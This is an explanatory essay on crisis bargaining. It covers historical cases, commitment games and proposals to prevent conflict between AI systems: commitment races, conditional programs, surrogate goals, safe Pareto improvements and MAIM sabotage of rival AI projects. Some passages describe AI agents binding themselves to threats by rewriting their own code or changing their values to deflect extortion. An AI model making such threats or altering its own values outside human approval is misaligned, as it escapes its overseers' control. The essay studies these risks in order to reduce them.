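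The terms of the settlement made it easier for both leaders to accept. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, as long as Soviet officials never mentioned it. The secrecy hid this concession from the audience that might have punished him for it. Khrushchev seems to have decided to withdraw before the offer about Turkey reached him. His retreat still hurt him, since Cuba was one of the main charges against him when his colleagues removed him two years later.

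Some scholars doubt that a contest of nerves explains such crises. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a government can pressure a nuclear-armed rival if it has a limited conventional attack that would work without causing more escalation than the government wants. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American military chiefs believed they lacked such an option. They thought that bombing only the missile sites would be dangerous and ineffective, and would rather have done nothing. Using more force usually brings more risk, and Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds this trade-off to the model of a contest of nerves. When risk rises steeply with force, large conflicts become less likely but small ones become more likely.

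### Why deadlock can favour a gamble

In the Cuban missile crisis, the main danger was an accidental disaster, but a standoff can also end because one side takes a drastic step on purpose. Suppose a country can either accept a settlement worth 40 or launch an offensive that has a 20 per cent chance of gaining 100 and otherwise gains nothing. The offensive is worth only 20 on average, so the country should settle.

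A country might attack at once if an offensive had a 50 per cent chance of success but would soon be impossible, like the declining side in Powell's model of preventive war. A country that is running out of food or money faces similar pressure, because it can't wait for its rival to tire.

The leader's interests may also differ from the country's. Suppose the leader will lose power unless the country wins. Settling then guarantees the leader's downfall, while the offensive offers a 20 per cent chance of avoiding it. Political scientists call taking such a chance "gambling for resurrection". In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) study how voters can control a head of state who knows more about a foreign conflict than they do. Voters who punish failure discourage reckless wars, but they also give a losing leader a reason to keep fighting.

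In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argued that what happens to leaders who lose a war depends on their type of government. Democratic leaders usually lose only their office, and a harsh dictator can often survive a modest defeat by crushing the opposition. Leaders of governments in between may face exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat, so they have little more to lose from a complete one.

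People may also take gambles that aren't even in their own interest. In a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 92 per cent of participants preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble would cost them 3,200 on average.

### Germany's submarines, 1917

By the end of 1916, neither side could break through on the Western Front, and the British blockade had left many Germans living on turnips. Germany had barred its submarines from sinking ships without warning, largely to keep the United States out of the war. On 22 December the chief of the naval staff, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, proposed lifting this restriction. He warned that if the war was not decided by the autumn of 1917, it would exhaust everybody and end disastrously for Germany.

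Holtzendorff estimated that Britain depended on about 10.75 million tons of shipping, of which 3 million came from neutral countries. He thought submarines could sink 600,000 tons a month and frighten away two-fifths of the neutral ships. In five months, Britain would lose 3 million tons to sinkings and another 1.2 million as neutral ships stayed away, together 39 per cent of the total. He predicted that Britain would ask for peace before 1 August, and that the United States would probably join the war but too late to matter.

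Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed unrestricted submarine warfare. At a meeting with the Kaiser on 9 January 1917, he called it Germany's last card and said nobody could prove that it would work. But the Allies had just rejected a German offer of peace talks, and he gave way to the military. The campaign began on 1 February, and the United States declared war on 6 April.

The submarines beat Holtzendorff's target, sinking an average of about 650,000 tons a month from February to June. Britain avoided surrender by organising its ships into convoys, growing more food and keeping most neutral shipping. By the end of the war, about two million American soldiers had reached France. Holtzendorff had misjudged Britain's response, which was much harder to calculate than the sinkings.

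Goemans argues that Germany's rulers, one of his main examples, expected to lose power at home if they made peace without large gains. That helps explain why they rejected a modest settlement, but they also had more ordinary reasons to act, since their people were hungry and the admiral was promising victory within six months. They had more time than they thought. A revolution broke out in Russia in March 1917, and by December the Russians had stopped fighting.

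### Japan's decision for war, 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and it bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the American government froze Japan's assets and cut off the oil. It wanted Japan to withdraw from China as well as Indochina.

Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of Japan's naval staff, told the Emperor on 31 July 1941 that Japan had enough oil for two years, or eighteen months if it went to war. He wasn't sure Japan could win. The navy was then about 70 per cent as strong as the American one, but it expected to fall to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944 because the United States was building so many ships. At a meeting on 1 November, the finance minister asked when Japan could go to war and win. Nagano answered that the time for war was now and would not come later, but he would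 not predict what would happen after the first two years.

Other estimates were more pessimistic. In August a government institute had young officials and officers simulate a war with the United States, and they concluded that Japan would lose. Hideki Tojo, then the war minister and soon to be prime minister, replied that wars do not always go according to plan. The government's ideas for ending the war relied on Germany defeating Britain and on Americans losing the will to fight.

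Going to war could still make sense to people who found the American terms almost as bad as defeat. Suppose they valued keeping their empire at 100, the American terms at 20 and defeat at 0. They would then choose war if they saw more than a 20 per cent chance of success. If the terms had been worth 40, they would have needed more than a 40 per cent chance. Japan's leaders never wrote down such numbers, and the way they decided gives reason to doubt that they weighed the odds carefully. Some senior naval officers privately doubted that Japan could win but would not say so plainly in front of the army, which had competed with the navy for money and steel for years. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

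### When deadlock leads to talks

Deadlock can also persuade enemies to negotiate. The political scientist William Zartman argued that talks become possible in a "mutually hurting stalemate", when both sides believe they can't win by escalating and find the deadlock painful. Each side must also think the other is willing to look for a way out. Zartman considered these conditions necessary for successful talks, but not sufficient.

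In El Salvador, for example, left-wing guerrillas launched their largest offensive in November 1989, after almost ten years of civil war, and occupied parts of the capital. The popular uprising they had hoped for didn't happen, but the army couldn't destroy them. Each side had tried its best option and failed. Over the next two years, both also faced losing foreign support. In January 1992 they signed a peace agreement under which the government cut back the army and the guerrillas became a political party.

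Germany and Japan were suffering too, but each still had an untried plan. Their leaders could hope that an all-out submarine campaign or a surprise attack would succeed where everything else had failed. They also thought their position would worsen with time. The deals they could expect looked ruinous, whereas a deal let the Salvadoran guerrillas keep pursuing their aims through elections.

Critics complain that a hurting stalemate is too easy to recognise after talks have succeeded. Zartman answered that researchers can look for evidence, before talks begin, that leaders see no way to win. It is still hard to use his theory to predict when talks will start, because pain may make people more determined for years before it makes them willing to talk.

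### Would a standoff over AI be similar?

No two countries have yet had a standoff over powerful AI, so we can only infer from these models and cases how one might unfold. Powell thinks brinkmanship can occur when the two sides' actions could accidentally cause an outcome that both consider worse than giving in. A dispute between the United States and China over AI could meet these conditions. Almost any government would consider nuclear war worse than conceding, and hacking a data centre or putting forces on alert could start a chain of retaliation. If leaders thought that losing the AI race would end their country's independence, they might accept risks closer to 50 per cent than to 2 per cent.

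*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts crises by whether either side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. Brinkmanship describes crises in which leaders have poor control and neither side has much reason to use nuclear weapons first. If AI threatened one side's ability to retaliate in such a crisis, that side would gain a reason to use its weapons first, and the crisis would be more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis.

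AI could also weaken leaders' control over a crisis. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks that applies Schelling's ideas to AI, faster decisions, less human involvement and false information are likely to make crises more random. That doesn't necessarily mean more disasters, because Powell cites a result by Barry Nalebuff that if a crisis becomes dangerous more quickly, both sides quit sooner and the total risk they run stays the same. But this result holds only if both sides know how dangerous the crisis is, and in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the leaders found out very late.

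An AI standoff would lack some of the pressures that drove Germany and Japan. Nobody is starving because of the AI race, and the companies in it are earning a lot of money. An American president also seems unlikely to face prison for agreeing to slow down. But backing down could still hurt leaders politically at home, particularly if their governments have told the public they must win. The American government titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

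A deadlock over AI may not cause enough suffering to push either side into talks. Both sides would also usually have something left to try. The Salvadoran guerrillas knew their best plan had failed, but an AI developer can always hope that its next model will break the deadlock. A government that was falling behind might then gamble on using such a model before anyone knew whether it was safe.

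## Does it help to bind oneself to a threat?

A side that can't retreat has an advantage in a standoff, as long as its rival knows this. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of union leaders who want $2 an hour and stir up their members until the leaders could not accept less even if they wished to. Management must then pay $2 or face a strike. But if management has promised its shareholders just as firmly not to pay $2, there will be a strike that neither side wanted.

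### When both sides commit

Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1. Each decides whether to commit to a tough demand or stay flexible, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what one side gets for each pair of choices.

| | Rival stays flexible | Rival commits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Commit | 0.9 | −D |

As with the two drivers at the narrow bridge, there are two equilibria in which one side commits and the other gives way. But if nothing tells the two sides which of them should give way, each has to guess. In a third equilibrium, each commits with a probability p that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices:

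0.9 × (1 − p) − D × p = 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p,

which gives p = 0.4 / (D + 0.5). If D is 9.5, each side commits 4 per cent of the time, and both commit in 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16 per cent, of encounters. On average each side gets 0.484, slightly less than the 0.5 it would get if neither could commit.

The worse the disaster would be, the less often it happens. If D is 99.5, each side commits 0.4 per cent of the time, and disaster follows in about one encounter in 60,000. This holds only if both sides know how bad the disaster would be. If both thought D was 1.5 when it was really 9.5, each would commit 20 per cent of the time, and disaster would follow in 4 per cent of encounters.

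Small risks add up when encounters are repeated. If each encounter carries a 0.16 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 15 per cent over 100 encounters and 80 per cent over 1,000. However, rivals who expect to meet again have more to lose. If a disaster would end the relationship, each side would also lose about half a prize for every encounter still to come. With 100 encounters to go, its loss would be about 58 prizes instead of 9.5, and the risk in the first encounter would fall to about 0.005 per cent. The risk would rise again towards the end, but the total over all 100 encounters would be about 3 per cent. The two sides might also learn to take turns, which would remove the risk altogether. But a side that wanted a reputation for never giving way would have an extra reason to commit in the early encounters.

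Real negotiators can usually abandon a public demand if they are willing to accept a loss. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model of this, two sides make demands. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each side learns what it would lose by backing down but not what the other would lose. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford found that when large losses from backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement. This is probably because a side that expects to lose little by backing down sees little risk in demanding too much, and occasionally both sides then find that they would lose a lot.

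Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a gloomier result in 2008. In their model, each side can try to bind itself at a small cost before talks begin, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If q is less than 1, both sides try, and there is a probability of q² that both succeed and end up in conflict. If attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time, conflict occurs in 81 per cent of cases. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* summarises the finding as showing that such conflict may be unavoidable if the parties can commit only before they negotiate and their attempts might fail.

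In that model, a collision is no worse than giving in to a rival that demands everything, so each side has little to lose by trying to commit. That may be true of a failed business deal, but not of a nuclear war. In the game above, a collision is far worse than conceding, and unreliable commitments don't change the risk of disaster. If half of all attempts failed, each side would try 8 per cent of the time instead of 4, and both would succeed at once just as often.

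Commitments may also wear off. Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014) found that the two sides then start with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the eventual deal. If each commitment had a 10 per cent chance of lapsing every month, the wait would average about five months; at 1 per cent, it would average more than four years. People lose office or change their minds, but software can keep to a demand indefinitely, so commitments made by AI could produce longer deadlocks.

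Having more parties can make the outcome worse. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium in which the parties waste some of what they could have shared, but no such equilibrium exists when a majority can decide. A treaty on AI would probably need the consent of every major AI power, because none would accept being outvoted.

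### Racing to commit first

When two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, the first to throw away the steering wheel gets to cross, provided the other sees it happen. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worried that powerful AI systems would feel the same pressure to commit early. He had in mind agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in. Unless it has a reputation to protect, it will also give in to a credible threat, however unfairly the threat arose. An agent that learns of the other's commitment before making its own is therefore at a disadvantage, which gives each a reason to commit before it has thought carefully or learned much about the other.

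In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each decide to punish anybody who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, they end up at war. This could happen even if both were trying to be fair. Suppose they must divide 100 computers, and A can't use more than 50 of them. One well-known rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each of them 50. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, so A gets 33 and B gets 67. If A insists on the first rule and B on the second, they demand 117 computers between them.

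Kokotajlo argues that even systems wiser than people might foresee this problem and still commit too soon, because each would gain individually by committing sooner, even though they would gain collectively by waiting to learn more. He also responds to the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. An AI, he says, could bind itself simply by altering its code, others might find it easier to believe, and it might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He says he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

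Some decision theorists think an agent can discourage unfair demands by occasionally refusing them. In the game above, suppose a side usually gives in to a demand for 0.9 but refuses 4 per cent of the time, whatever the consequences. The demand is worth 0.96 × 0.9 − 0.04 × 9.5, or 0.484, to the rival, which would do better to accept half. But this deters only a rival that knows about the policy before it commits. If the rival commits first, the refusals lead to disaster.

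*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, originally claimed that an AI could escape a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. This left the more modest claim that the proposed solution could keep a slight overlap between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

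For states, the danger depends on whether a government can bind itself to a threat. Most governments can reverse a policy, so a rival would need convincing evidence that a particular government could not. Kokotajlo's argument therefore applies more directly to AI systems that control their own code than to presidents who take advice from AI.

### Perimeter and automated retaliation

The Soviet "dead hand" system, officially called Perimeter, entered service in January 1985. Its sensors could detect the light, ground shaking, radiation and pressure from nuclear explosions. If leaders had switched it on in a crisis and an attack then destroyed the high command, the system could launch a rocket that would transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on how automatic it was, but most say a few officers in a deep bunker still had to approve the launch.

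The Soviet government kept the system secret, and the public in the West learned of it only in the 1990s. Like the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, it couldn't deter a rival that didn't know about it. In the game above, a side that commits in secret runs the same risk of disaster, but its rival has no reason to give way.

The secret system may still have made war less likely in another way. Soviet leaders who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, instead of launching at once for fear of dying before they could give the order.

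How much danger automatic retaliation adds depends on what triggers it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on high clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a false alarm and waited for confirmation, which never came. A machine that launched on that warning alone would have started a nuclear war. Perimeter was much less likely to make that mistake because it relied on signs of explosions on Soviet soil. A government that used AI to retaliate automatically against sabotage or hacking would have to rely on weaker evidence, because an accident can look like sabotage and hackers can disguise where they come from.

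AI could also let rivals commit to threats faster. Suppose two rivals each commit at a random moment within the same 100 days, and each needs a day to discover what the other has done. The chance that both commit before either finds out is about 2 per cent. If AI lets both commit within two days but discovery still takes a day, the chance rises to 75 per cent. If AI also cuts discovery to an hour, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Faster commitment is therefore dangerous mainly when rivals can't also discover each other's commitments faster.

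One AI might be able to read another's source code, which is much better evidence of its commitments than a speech or a treaty. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that this could make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive. The Center, a London research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, hopes the same openness could make cooperative commitments possible.

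### Commitments that depend on the other side's

Game theorists have studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. In the prize game, a player could submit a program that accepts half if the other program is identical and otherwise commits to demanding 0.9. If both players submit this program, each gets 0.5. A player who submits anything else against it gets at most 0.1, so neither gains by switching.

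This works only if the programs match exactly. Two developers who wrote the same rule in slightly different code would still get the disaster. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, proposed a more tolerant program for games of this kind. With a small probability it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. If both sides use it, each simulation starts another, until one of them cooperates unconditionally and the chain ends. If the chance of unconditional cooperation is 5 per cent, the chain lasts about 20 steps on average.

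*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extended this idea to rivals with secrets. In its example, one country offers to divide a territory with another without knowing whether the other's army is weak or strong. The second country could invite inspectors to check, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack.

Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each country 0.1, and a strong second country would win 70 per cent of the time. It can expect 0.6 from war, and the first country can expect 0.2. A deal giving the second country 0.7 and the first 0.3 would be better for both. But suppose an attack on the weak point would cost the second country 0.3. If it let the inspectors in and the first country then attacked, it would be left with 0.4. It would rather keep its secret, even if the first country then assumes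 it is weak, offers too little and starts a war.

With conditional commitments, the second country could disclose its secrets only to a program that would offer 0.7 and not attack the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that rivals with this ability can always reach an equilibrium that wastes nothing, even if each begins with secrets. They call their framework an idealised standard because neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough to meet it.

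For the plan to work, each side must be sure that the program it inspects is the one that will act. Reading the code may also reveal the secrets before the two sides have agreed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the two AI systems could inspect each other inside a sealed computer, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything it should not. Rivals would have to trust that computer and be able to interpret each other's neural networks, whose commitments may be spread across billions of numbers. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

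Even perfect transparency would not settle who gets what. In the prize game, conditional programs can support an equal split, but they can also support a split of 0.9 and 0.1, because the side that gets 0.1 can do no better against a rival ready to punish it. If each side submits a program that accepts only its preferred split, they can still end up in conflict.

### Giving threats a harmless target

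Other proposals accept that threats will sometimes fail and try to make the failures less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld suggested in unpublished work in 2016 that an agent could be given a surrogate goal, and Tobias Baumann coined the term the following year. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice fears Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If all goes well, Bob threatens to make the sphere instead.

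Suppose Bob carries out one in 50 of his threats to kill Alice because he has misjudged whether she will pay, and her death counts as a loss of 1,000. Each threat then gives her an expected loss of 20, besides any money she hands over. If Bob instead threatens to make the sphere and she pays as often as before, she still loses the money, but the expected loss of 20 disappears by her original values.

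Bob has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. Once she cares, she has a reason to hide it, or to adopt another surrogate goal to protect the first. Baumann suggests that this may be easier for an AI, which could have the surrogate goal from the start and let others inspect it. The goal must also not interfere with ordinary activities, so Baumann chose an object that almost never occurs. Finally, it must not give Bob a reason to threaten both targets at once.

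The new threat should also be about as attractive to Bob as the old one. If it is more attractive, Alice will face more extortion, and if it is less attractive, Bob may stick to death threats or punish her for making the change. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models how hard this balance is to achieve when Bob knows things that Alice does not. Suppose Bob would lose 1 unit of utility by carrying out a death threat if the police are weak and 5 if they are strong, only he knows which, and he would lose 3 by making the sphere. He will still threaten her life if the police are weak, but if they are strong he will threaten to make the sphere, and may do so in cases where he would previously have made no threat. Alice could choose a surrogate for which his loss would be less than 1, but that would make extortion more profitable whether the police were weak or strong.

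*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) begins to apply the idea to agents built on large language models. In its example, the agent cares about preventing people from burning money, so a rival can threaten to burn money instead of threatening to harm the agent's owner. Baumann's conditions still apply, and a government would have to be confident that its rival's AI would treat the two kinds of threat alike.

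### Making conflict cheaper without encouraging it

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how two sides bargain that leaves neither worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The two sides don't have to agree on what is fair or who would have won. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) studied players who send representatives to bargain for them. The players can jointly tell their representatives to consider only certain strategies and to value outcomes differently than the players do.

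Suppose two governments let AI systems play the prize game for them. They arrange to lose only 0.5 each in a collision, perhaps by having the systems destroy money instead of starting a war, but they instruct the systems to act as if the loss were 9.5. The systems still commit 4 per cent of the time, but each government's expected payoff rises from 0.484 to 0.498.

The plan backfires if the systems respond to the real damage from a collision. With D at 0.5, each system would commit 40 per cent of the time, 16 per cent of encounters would end in a collision, and each government could expect a payoff of only 0.34. Insured drivers may take less care for a similar reason. The governments themselves could cause this problem by building more aggressive systems because they expect collisions to do little damage.

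Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this by changing all the payoffs together. In one example, two players choose whether to dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, though it would never choose to do so by itself. Conceding gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0. The table lists Player 1's payoff first.

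| Choices | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Neither dares | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the new game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Both games have an equilibrium in which each player dares one time in six, but a player's expected payoff in that equilibrium is 2.67 in the original game and 3.83 in the new one.

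The extra value comes from the option to concede. In the new game, the players bind themselves to act on the result, and each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. Unless both write "dare", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 3, 4 or 5. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real collision and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve.

The argument assumes that players ignore any option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption might fail if a player is terrified of −9 but could tolerate −2, and so dares more often in the new game. The argument also needs some unused value to share, and the prize game has none because every outcome except a collision already uses the whole prize. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that outsiders can sometimes provide the missing value, for instance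 by buying a contract whose payout depends on the result.

Rival governments would also need a way to enforce the payments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines promises that are easier to check, such as disarmament, where the other side can detect a breach afterwards. But detecting a breach would be little help if the rival had already gained a decisive strategic advantage by then.

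In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose programs that make their usual demands and renegotiate only if those demands clash. This, too, requires each side to believe that the prospect of renegotiation won't make the other greedier. In the prize game, if both sides expected a clash to leave them with 0.1 each, the same as conceding, neither would lose anything by committing. Both would then always commit and end up with 0.1.

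Sceptics ask why anyone should work on this now, since AI systems powerful enough to cause such conflicts might discover these methods themselves. Supporters reply that people or early AI systems could rule these methods out by mistake. For example, if a developer forbade its AI to change its values without human approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal in a war that had cut it off from its overseers. The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February on what AI companies could do to make safe Pareto improvements more likely, and published a research agenda in April (*Summer Update 2026*, 2026). *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test whether current models reason in ways that would rule out such agreements.

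## Can the threat of sabotage stop a race to superintelligence?

Governments can threaten to wreck a rival's AI project even without AI systems that read each other's code. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on developing the most advanced AI, and wrote in *TIME* that the countries that joined should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In March 2025, the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* applied a similar idea to rivals that have signed no treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

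Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the idea that no state will try to dominate the others through AI because each knows its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

### How the threat is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that the superpowers are already in this position. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja repeated the reasons in a September 2025 reply to critics, published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. They argue that training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies also have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the same weaknesses in the United States. Taiwan makes most of the chips, moving production home would take years, and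 Chinese components in American data centres could hide tools for sabotage.

The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* starts with spying and covert sabotage, moves to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and ends with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A rival can back down at any rung. Oscar Delaney adds more steps in his essay for IAPS. A government might secretly hire criminals to cut a data centre's cables, or assassinate leading researchers. His highest step is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would burn out electronics across much of the country. He thinks China is much less likely to take the later steps than the earlier ones.

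Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest ways to make the situation more stable. Governments could discuss which projects would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals panic. Inspections would gradually replace some of the spying.

MAIM deters rivals differently from mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to punish the attacker afterwards, while a state that threatens to sabotage an AI project aims to convince its rival that the project would fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say critics are wrong to look for a secure second strike in MAIM, because sabotage would come before any attack.

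David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that denial usually carries less risk of escalation than punishment, but that it has to be very likely to work, or a determined state will risk going ahead. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

### How well does sabotage have to work?

Suppose rivals have a 60 per cent chance of detecting a bid for superintelligence and a 70 per cent chance of stopping it once they have found it. They then stop 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, of bids, and the other 58 per cent succeed. If success is worth V to the government making the bid, and failure brings a penalty F, the bid is worth

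0.58 × V − 0.42 × F.

If holding back has a payoff of zero, the government will hold back only when F is more than about 1.4 times the prize (0.58 / 0.42). At these odds, rivals must threaten to punish the bid as well as stop it to deter the government.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, that a government that halts its own project loses it, just as it would if rivals wrecked it. The penalty F therefore includes only losses beyond the project itself. If these come to a tenth of the prize, rivals would have to stop about 91 per cent of bids to deter them.

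The penalty needed to deter a government also depends on what it expects to happen if it holds back. If it expects its rival to race ahead, leaving it with a loss worth half the prize, the penalty has to be about 2.6 times the prize. If it instead expects a share of slower, joint progress worth 0.4 of the prize, a penalty of about 0.4 of the prize is enough. A threat of sabotage therefore works much better when the side making it also makes a believable promise to hold back.

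Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats of sabotage would be useful even against a government set on racing. The threats would push that government towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. If it pressed on anyway, everyone would know its intentions. These benefits are real, but the government making the threats could gain all of them and still lose the race.

The saboteur has a decision to make too. Its threat is credible only if the loss it expects to avert is greater than the loss it risks by starting a war. Suppose it would lose 500 from a war. Sabotage is then worth

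(chance the bid is real × chance of stopping it × loss if it succeeds) − (risk of war × 500).

The table applies this to three rungs of the ladder, with made-up odds.

| Action | Chance of stopping the bid | Risk of war | Value if the bid is certain and would cost 100 | Value if the bid is 50% likely and would cost 100 | Value if the bid is certain and would cost 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 20% | 1% | 15 | 5 | 95 |
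| Open sabotage | 35% | 5% | 10 | −7.5 | 150 |
| Missile strikes | 70% | 20% | −30 | −65 | 250 |

A saboteur that would lose 100 from its rival's success does best with a covert cyberattack, so a threat of missile strikes would be a bluff. A rival that knew this would expect sabotage to stop only 12 per cent of bids (0.6 × 0.2), and deterring that rival would take a penalty of more than seven times the prize.

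If the saboteur expects to lose as much from its rival's superintelligence as from a war, missile strikes become its best choice and its threat is believable. But the rival probably also sees enormous value in superintelligence. MIRI similarly argues that a government will be very hard to deter if it sees superintelligence as its only path to lasting security.

### Would anyone see the bid coming?

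Outsiders can see little of a rival's AI, so a saboteur might miss a real bid for superintelligence or hit a harmless project. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold fears that this uncertainty could push each side to attack first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage could improve visibility by letting governments demand inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. The government could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but he notes that states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

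Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. Governments that want leverage over each other would have reason to develop better checks, such as chips that reveal their location and AI-assisted inspections. In the example above, raising the chance of detection from 60 to 90 per cent would cut the necessary penalty from 1.4 to about 0.6 times the prize.

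They are right that the fear exists anyway. But if governments come to regard sabotage as a normal response to a dangerous AI project, they may act on weaker evidence than they would today. The fourth and fifth columns of the table show how much the evidence matters. When the saboteur is only half sure that the bid is real, open sabotage is no longer worth the risk, but a covert cyberattack still is.

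A bid for superintelligence also has to survive sabotage by every rival. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little chance of catching up. If Russia and China each had a 42 per cent chance of stopping an American bid, and their chances were independent, the bid would succeed only 34 per cent of the time. A penalty of half the prize would then deter the bid. But Russia could also attack a harmless project by mistake. If each country had a 5 per cent annual chance of doing so, the chance of at least one such attack would be almost 10 per cent per year.

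### Where is the red line?

Everyone can tell when a country has launched a nuclear missile. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask what event in AI development would be as clear. A developer could move towards superintelligence in steps so small that no single step seems worth going to war over, a tactic known as salami slicing.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. Abecassis objects that companies will approach this point gradually, as AI takes over more of their research. A model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, so even a company with no plan for a recursion could come close to the line. A model can also improve after training when people give it better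 tools. Even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and a foreign government would have to judge all this from outside.

A rival's small steps toward superintelligence are hard to resist. Suppose the rival will get there in ten steps, and the saboteur loses 10 with each one. Responding carries an expected loss of 25 from the risk of war. The saboteur would lose less by ignoring any single step, but it would lose 100 by ignoring all ten. It should therefore respond early, when it can still prevent most of the loss, but at each step it can tell itself that one more will do little harm and that there will still be time to act.

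According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead those countries to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew they never would.

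These examples show that some vagueness is tolerable, but in these cases it is easy to tell when the line has been crossed. Everyone would notice if the lights went out across the United States, and a plane is either in a country's airspace or outside it. An American company, however, might let AI do nearly all of its research without anyone in Beijing, or even in Washington, knowing that something important had changed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail to make the line clear, the first acts of sabotage will, but a developer would then learn where the line is by crossing it.

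### Can sabotage stop a programme or only delay it?

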